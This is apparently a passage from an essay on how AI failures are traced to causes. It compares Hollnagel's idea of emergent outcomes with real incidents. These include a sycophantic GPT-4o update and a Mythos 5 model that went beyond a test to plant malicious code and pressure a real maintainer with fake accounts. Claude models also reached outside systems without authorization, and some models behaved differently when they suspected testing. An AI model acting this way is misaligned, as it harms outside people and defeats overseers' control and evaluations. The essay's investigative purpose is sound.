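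How investigators classify an outcome could also depend on the agent's intent. Suppose the agent in the rounding example had introduced its habit deliberately to cause a billing error. The reviewers might behave exactly as before, and the codebase might look the same. But the harm would have an originating cause that investigators would want to remove, and it would be a mistake to call it a coincidence of ordinary variations.

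### What practitioners make of emergence and resonance

A FRAM analysis also depends on what analysts take "emergence" and "resonance" to mean. In *Using expert perspectives to explore factors affecting choice of methods*, Farooqi, Ryan and Cobb (2021) consulted 29 safety experts from industries such as rail, aviation and nuclear power, 11 in interviews and 18 in focus groups. The study does not concern AI, but it is useful evidence of how practitioners read Hollnagel.

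Only the focus groups did the relevant exercise. They read Hollnagel's definitions of the two principles, then looked for resonance in a railway procedure in which a signaller closes a line so that maintenance staff can work on it. The researchers judged that 14 of the 18 participants understood the principles and 12 found complex examples of resonance. Understanding was more common among participants who already knew FRAM (11 of 13) than among those with little or no experience of it (3 of 5). One participant called resonance "a metaphor that doesn't really speak to me".

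The participants' examples were mostly causal. For instance, the signaller might close the line in the wrong place because someone had requested the wrong location or confirmed the wrong details. Participants described a "knock-on effect", or a mistake "propagating" to a later step that was not next in the sequence. One participant defined resonance as "slightly bad performance by several people" that adds up to really bad performance. Many of these are small errors, whereas Hollnagel's theory describes blameless variations. Another participant took the stronger reading, that it is "not always possible to identify the causes".

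The study can't show which reading is right. Farooqi and colleagues judged the answers by Hollnagel's own definitions, and when three participants saw only step-by-step dependencies, they counted this as difficulty with the concepts. The groups were also small, and the 13 participants who knew FRAM all worked for a European agency concerned with rail safety. Still, people who the researchers judged had understood Hollnagel kept describing accidents in terms of errors and their effects.

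It is also hard to test whether a FRAM model is correct. Grabbe, Gales and colleagues (2021), in *Functional Resonance Analysis in an Overtaking Situation in Road Traffic*, compared how human drivers and automation vary when they overtake. According to a summary on the FRAM website, *Interaction between drivers and automated vehicles*, they concluded that designers should aim for automation that adapts to and works with the driver, instead of full automation. They derived this recommendation from a model, and the summary doesn't report that anyone measured its effect on crashes. *Assessing the reliability and validity of an FRAM model*, which uses the same kind of scenario, notes that the method lacks formal testing. Grabbe (2023) told a meeting of FRAM users that the models are only partly falsifiable, because interactions between functions are hard to prove empirically, and that researchers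 can calibrate the models rather than validate them. An AI company could therefore measure whether its reviews were getting worse and its permissions looser, and still struggle to show that the two had combined as a FRAM model predicted.

### Emergence in the wider AI safety literature

Writers on AI who follow Leveson apply the word "emergent" mainly to safety itself. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, explain that an emergent property is simple to describe for the whole system but needlessly complicated to describe in terms of its components. Safety can be emergent in this sense even if a particular accident happens because a part broke. Unlike Hollnagel's use of the word, this one therefore doesn't divide accidents into resultant and emergent ones.

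Kroll and colleagues support the claim that an accident can happen without any part failing. They write that many accidents happen even though everything in a system works as intended. One example they give is Chernobyl, where they say investigators found no specific component failure. A critic could reply that the reactor's design was itself a fault. They also write that an accident may have no single root cause because several factors contributed to it. This is a weaker claim than saying that the accident is not the sum of those factors, since the effects of several causes can simply add together.

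Their view of evidence and explanation is nearly the opposite of Hollnagel's strongest statements. They call the contributing factors causal, and they argue that people often knew of the hazards before famous disasters but, for social, political and economic reasons, did not act on them. They want AI developers to record decisions so that investigators can later work out how a system came to be in a given state, a practice called traceability. On this view, people may be able to both foresee and explain an accident in which no component failed.

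*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) adapts seven of Leveson's lessons to AI and seems more opposed to causal explanation. It recommends constraining a system and its interactions instead of trying to "explain safety concerns with causality". But it objects to explanations based on a chain of events that ends with a technical fault or an operator's mistake, and its own example of predictive policing is causal. Police make more arrests in neighborhoods they already patrol heavily, the arrests become training data, and the retrained model carries the bias forward. This loop resembles codebase saturation, and engineers can't stop it by repairing the model alone. The example supports the claim that nobody can understand the outcome by studying the parts separately and adding up the results. It gives weaker support to the claim that nothing failed, because biased policing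 is a failure by most standards.

Other writers start from the sociologist Charles Perrow's 1984 normal accident theory, which holds that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and depend closely on one another. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites Maas's 2018 argument that AI is prone to such accidents, partly because it is opaque and fast and because developers are racing each other. But the paper describes the theory as being about multiple unexpected *failures*, so it does not support the claim that no part failed.

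In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, an earlier attempt to apply the theory to AI, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) examine the properties of systems near accidents "instead of seeking a root cause". This advice about where to look is compatible with every accident having causes. They add that operators cannot comprehend a normal accident, but investigators with more time and better records may still be able to explain it.

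Williams and Yampolskiy also describe a purely technical case that fits Hollnagel's description of an emergent outcome better than most of his own examples. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers began to use adaptive controllers, which continually estimate how the equipment they control responds. Some ran smoothly for a long time, suddenly began to oscillate, and then settled down again, which engineers called bursting. While the system was steady, the controller's input varied too little for it to estimate the equipment's behavior correctly, much as a driver learns little about how a car corners on a long straight road. Its estimates drifted until the system began to oscillate. The oscillations gave the controller the varied input it needed to correct its estimates, and the system became stable again. Each step caused the next, yet someone who inspected the system afterwards might find every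 part in working order and, without a recording, no sign of what had happened.

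## Can real AI failures be traced to particular causes?

When an adaptive controller bursts into oscillation and settles again, the episode may leave no sign unless someone was recording. AI companies usually keep logs of what their models received and produced, along with copies of the models, so they can investigate a failure in ways that nobody can investigate a nurse's headache. Since 2025, they have published enough about their failures to compare with Hollnagel's account.

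### Changes that passed their tests separately

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days and explained the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

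OpenAI makes an update like this by testing many small adjustments independently and then combining them in one model. This time the adjustments included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change "had looked beneficial individually" but that the changes may have helped make the model sycophantic "when combined".

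The suspected mechanism involves reinforcement learning, in which training software scores a model's answers using several reward signals and adjusts the model toward answers that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

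For example, suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 3 points above a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 2 points higher. Adding either new signal alone leaves the candid answer ahead by 1 point, but adding both puts the flattering answer ahead by 1. The scores simply add up, but the behavior that training rewards changes only when both new signals are present.

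Of the documented cases, this is the closest to an emergent outcome, but OpenAI's account doesn't establish that the changes had to combine. Each change looked good on its own in tests that did not measure sycophancy, so one of them could have done nearly all the damage and still passed. Withdrawing the update gave users a more balanced model again, which suggests that the update as a whole was a but-for cause but doesn't show which part of it mattered. OpenAI could investigate this by training versions of the model with different changes left out. Its account includes no such comparison, and a complete one would need a version for every combination of changes, which means 8 versions for three changes and 1,024 for ten. Leaving out one change at a time takes fewer versions, but it can miss causes that substitute for one another, which is Leveson's objection to the but-for test.

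It is also debatable whether nothing failed. OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But none of the evaluations required for release tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published model guidelines discourage it and staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed this against the good results, launched anyway, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

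So the individual changes may all have worked as intended, while the review fell short of the company's own standard. Hollnagel could answer that trusting good numbers over a vague impression is an ordinary adjustment that usually works. That helps explain the decision, but the missing test was still a gap. OpenAI said it would add evaluations for sycophancy and treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

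### Three bugs that looked like normal variation

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of poor or inconsistent answers. This first looked like normal variation in performance, but the company found three distinct bugs, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the bugs sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code in some outputs, and made the system pick lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

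The bugs overlapped in time. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quotes Anthropic's notices about two of them. One degraded a small percentage of responses from the model Sonnet 4 between August 5 and September 4, and became worse from August 29. The other affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and another model, Haiku 3.5, from August 26 to September 5. Someone using Sonnet 4 at the end of August could have run into either bug, or neither. Anthropic reported on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the "root causes" and deployed a mitigation for each.

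These outcomes are resultant in Hollnagel's sense, because identifiable parts malfunctioned. They are probably close to resultant in Lewes's sense too. If one bug spoils 1% of answers and an unrelated bug spoils 2%, together they spoil 2.98%, almost exactly the sum.

Even so, an observer in August could reasonably have called the decline emergent, because quality fluctuated, no broken part was visible, and no single explanation fitted all the complaints. The case is a good reason to treat "emergent" as a provisional label, as Lewes did. It shows that an investigator can't rule out a fault just because the variation looks ordinary, though it doesn't refute Hollnagel, who allowed for intermittent failures in software.

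### Replaying an incident

Engineers can restore an AI model from its saved weights, the numbers set during training, and run it from the same point hundreds of times. The restored model has no memory of the incident. Investigators can't rerun a hospital shift this way, because the patients have gone home and a nurse who reenacts the shift remembers how it ended.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, investigated the causes of an incident in July 2026. It had asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model went beyond the exercise, submitting malicious code to a real software project and creating fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. During the test, the model had referred to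 the people it was attacking as "personas", so the obvious hypothesis was that it attacked them because it thought they were part of the simulation.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this hypothesis. On long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's history with a summary so that the model has room to continue. They took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code, added information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the model was on the real internet, and let the model continue. They ran 25 replays with no additions, 25 with two, and so on up to 16 additions. They also asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

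After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it kept attacking at the same rate. With all 16 additions, it attacked in every replay. When the investigators also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

If the attack had depended only on the mistaken belief that the maintainer was simulated, correcting the belief should have stopped it. The replays are strong evidence against that explanation, though the belief may still have played some part. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models' answers gave 15 kinds of invalid justification for treating the maintainer as simulated. The most common in Mythos 5's answers was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers' projects contain one too. With so many justifications available,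 a model can still rely on others after one is corrected.

The investigators suspect that training favored reasoning toward whatever conclusion let the model finish its task. They call their evidence for this indirect because they lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the model. The replays weakened a simpler explanation but did not settle whether training was the deeper cause. The explicit prohibition made a large difference in the replays, but that does not make its absence the root cause of the incident.

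### Records that nobody has read

A log is only useful if someone looks at it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts, and the company didn't find the fourth incident, which dated from January, until August. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for review by Claude, which found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

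The January incident left a record, but for about seven months nobody recognized it as a record of an incident. The cause was hard to find but ordinary. In all four incidents, a misconfiguration had connected the model to the open internet during an exercise that was supposed to be offline.

### Where replay falls short

Language models normally generate text partly at random, so the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs in AISI's original testing. A single harmless replay would prove little. Repeated replays can be used to estimate how often such an outcome occurs under given conditions, but they don't explain why one particular run went as it did.

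Those estimates can be rough. If the replays are independent, 3 attacks in 25 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 31%, and even 25 in 25 are compatible with a true rate as low as about 86%. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) presents software that accounts for randomness by resampling a step of the run and measuring how the distribution of outcomes shifts.

Replaying an incident also changes the model's surroundings. AISI could not let the model attack a real person again, so another AI model simulated the responses of the websites and tools. The investigators also removed misleading words such as "persona" and "sim" from the original summary before all their experiments. Even the replays with no additions therefore differed from the original incident, and the results exclude any effect those words had.

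A model may also notice that its surroundings are artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results because it was too aware of the simulation. The same difficulty affects comparisons between models. In a broader set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%. But Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing whether they act as intended, so the investigators could not tell how much of the improvement was genuine.

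Investigators can rerun a model from its saved weights, but they can't readily tell from the weights why it acted as it did. Järviniemi and colleagues relied largely on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify either. They could show that an explicit prohibition mattered, but not what happened inside the model when it read one. This gap is serious, but it doesn't support the claim that the outcome had no causal explanation, since changing what the model read changed how often it attacked.

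### Searching for the decisive error

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) study systems in which several language-model agents take turns working on a task. They aim to automatically identify which agent caused a failure, and at which step.

They define the target with a but-for test. A mistake by agent i at step t in a failed run is replaced with a correct action, everything before it stays the same, and the later actions adjust. If the run then succeeds, the pair (i, t) is a *decisive error*. If a run contains several, the earliest counts as the cause.

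In a hypothetical case, agents are booking a train journey. At step 4, one reads last year's timetable. At step 9, another buys the ticket without checking the departure time, and the traveler misses the train. Correcting either mistake would have saved the trip, so both are decisive, and the rule picks step 4. A developer might reasonably prefer to fix step 9, because agents will come across old timetables again.

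The definition is less clear when either of two mistakes would have ruined the trip by itself. Correcting one still leaves the other, so neither seems decisive. Zhang and colleagues specify that later actions should adjust "to ensure correctness", so the earlier mistake counts as decisive, but only because the later one is corrected too. If no action was a mistake, as in the missed insulin example, no action fits the definition.

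The Who&When dataset contains 184 annotated failures from 127 systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours reading the logs and naming the single agent most responsible for each failure and the step where that agent went wrong. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, partly because several agents often made mistakes and which was worst could be a matter of opinion. They settled these cases by discussion.

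The researchers then asked language models to find the same agents and steps. They showed a model the whole log at once, showed it one step at a time, or had it repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the error. At best, the models named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. On logs from the one hand-designed system, no method named the right step more than 8.77% of the time.

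Newer models and methods have done better, but still not well. In *ReCast* (2026), the step-by-step approach found the labeled step between 11% and 32% of the time, depending on the data and on which of three 2026 models it used. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that its own method has the best step-level accuracy on both parts of Who&When, but every method it compares is still much worse at finding the step than at finding the agent.

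These scores don't show that many failures have no particular cause, though someone sympathetic to Hollnagel might read them that way. Experts labeled a step for every failure in the dataset, so a low score shows only that a model often failed to match their judgment. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that each failure had one cause, because the experts had to name one agent and one step whatever they found. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) still assumes a single cause, since it defines the target as the earliest critical error.

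The experts in the 2025 study also judged from the logs what a correction would have done, without rerunning the systems. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) calls for making the change and observing the result. *Causal Agent Replay* does this, and for steps that interact it estimates Shapley values, which average what each step adds over all the orders in which the steps could be counted. As at the review desk, the resulting shares of blame are only a convention, but a better one than giving all the blame to whichever step came first.

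### What an incident report should contain

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the European Commission published in July 2025, requires a root cause analysis from signatories that report a serious incident. They must describe the chain of events that led to the incident. Their analysis must cover the model outputs involved and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. Despite its name, this analysis can include several causes, but a company could comply by listing them without investigating whether they interacted.

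For an incident like the GPT-4o update, a useful report would also include:

- every change that may have contributed, when the company made it, which tests it passed, and what those tests could not detect;
- how the model behaves with each change removed and, where the company can afford it, with different combinations removed, along with the number of runs behind each figure;
- how the replays differed from the original conditions, and which records the company no longer has;
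- which repairs would each have been enough to prevent the outcome, and what each would cost.

OpenAI's account partly covers the first item, since it names several changes and openly describes what the tests missed, but it gives no figures for the second. The last item matters because a combined cause usually allows more than one repair. OpenAI might have avoided the sycophantic release by dropping the new feedback signal, giving the primary signal more weight, or testing for sycophancy and acting on the result. If the report had to name one root cause, the choice among these would probably depend on which was easiest to change.
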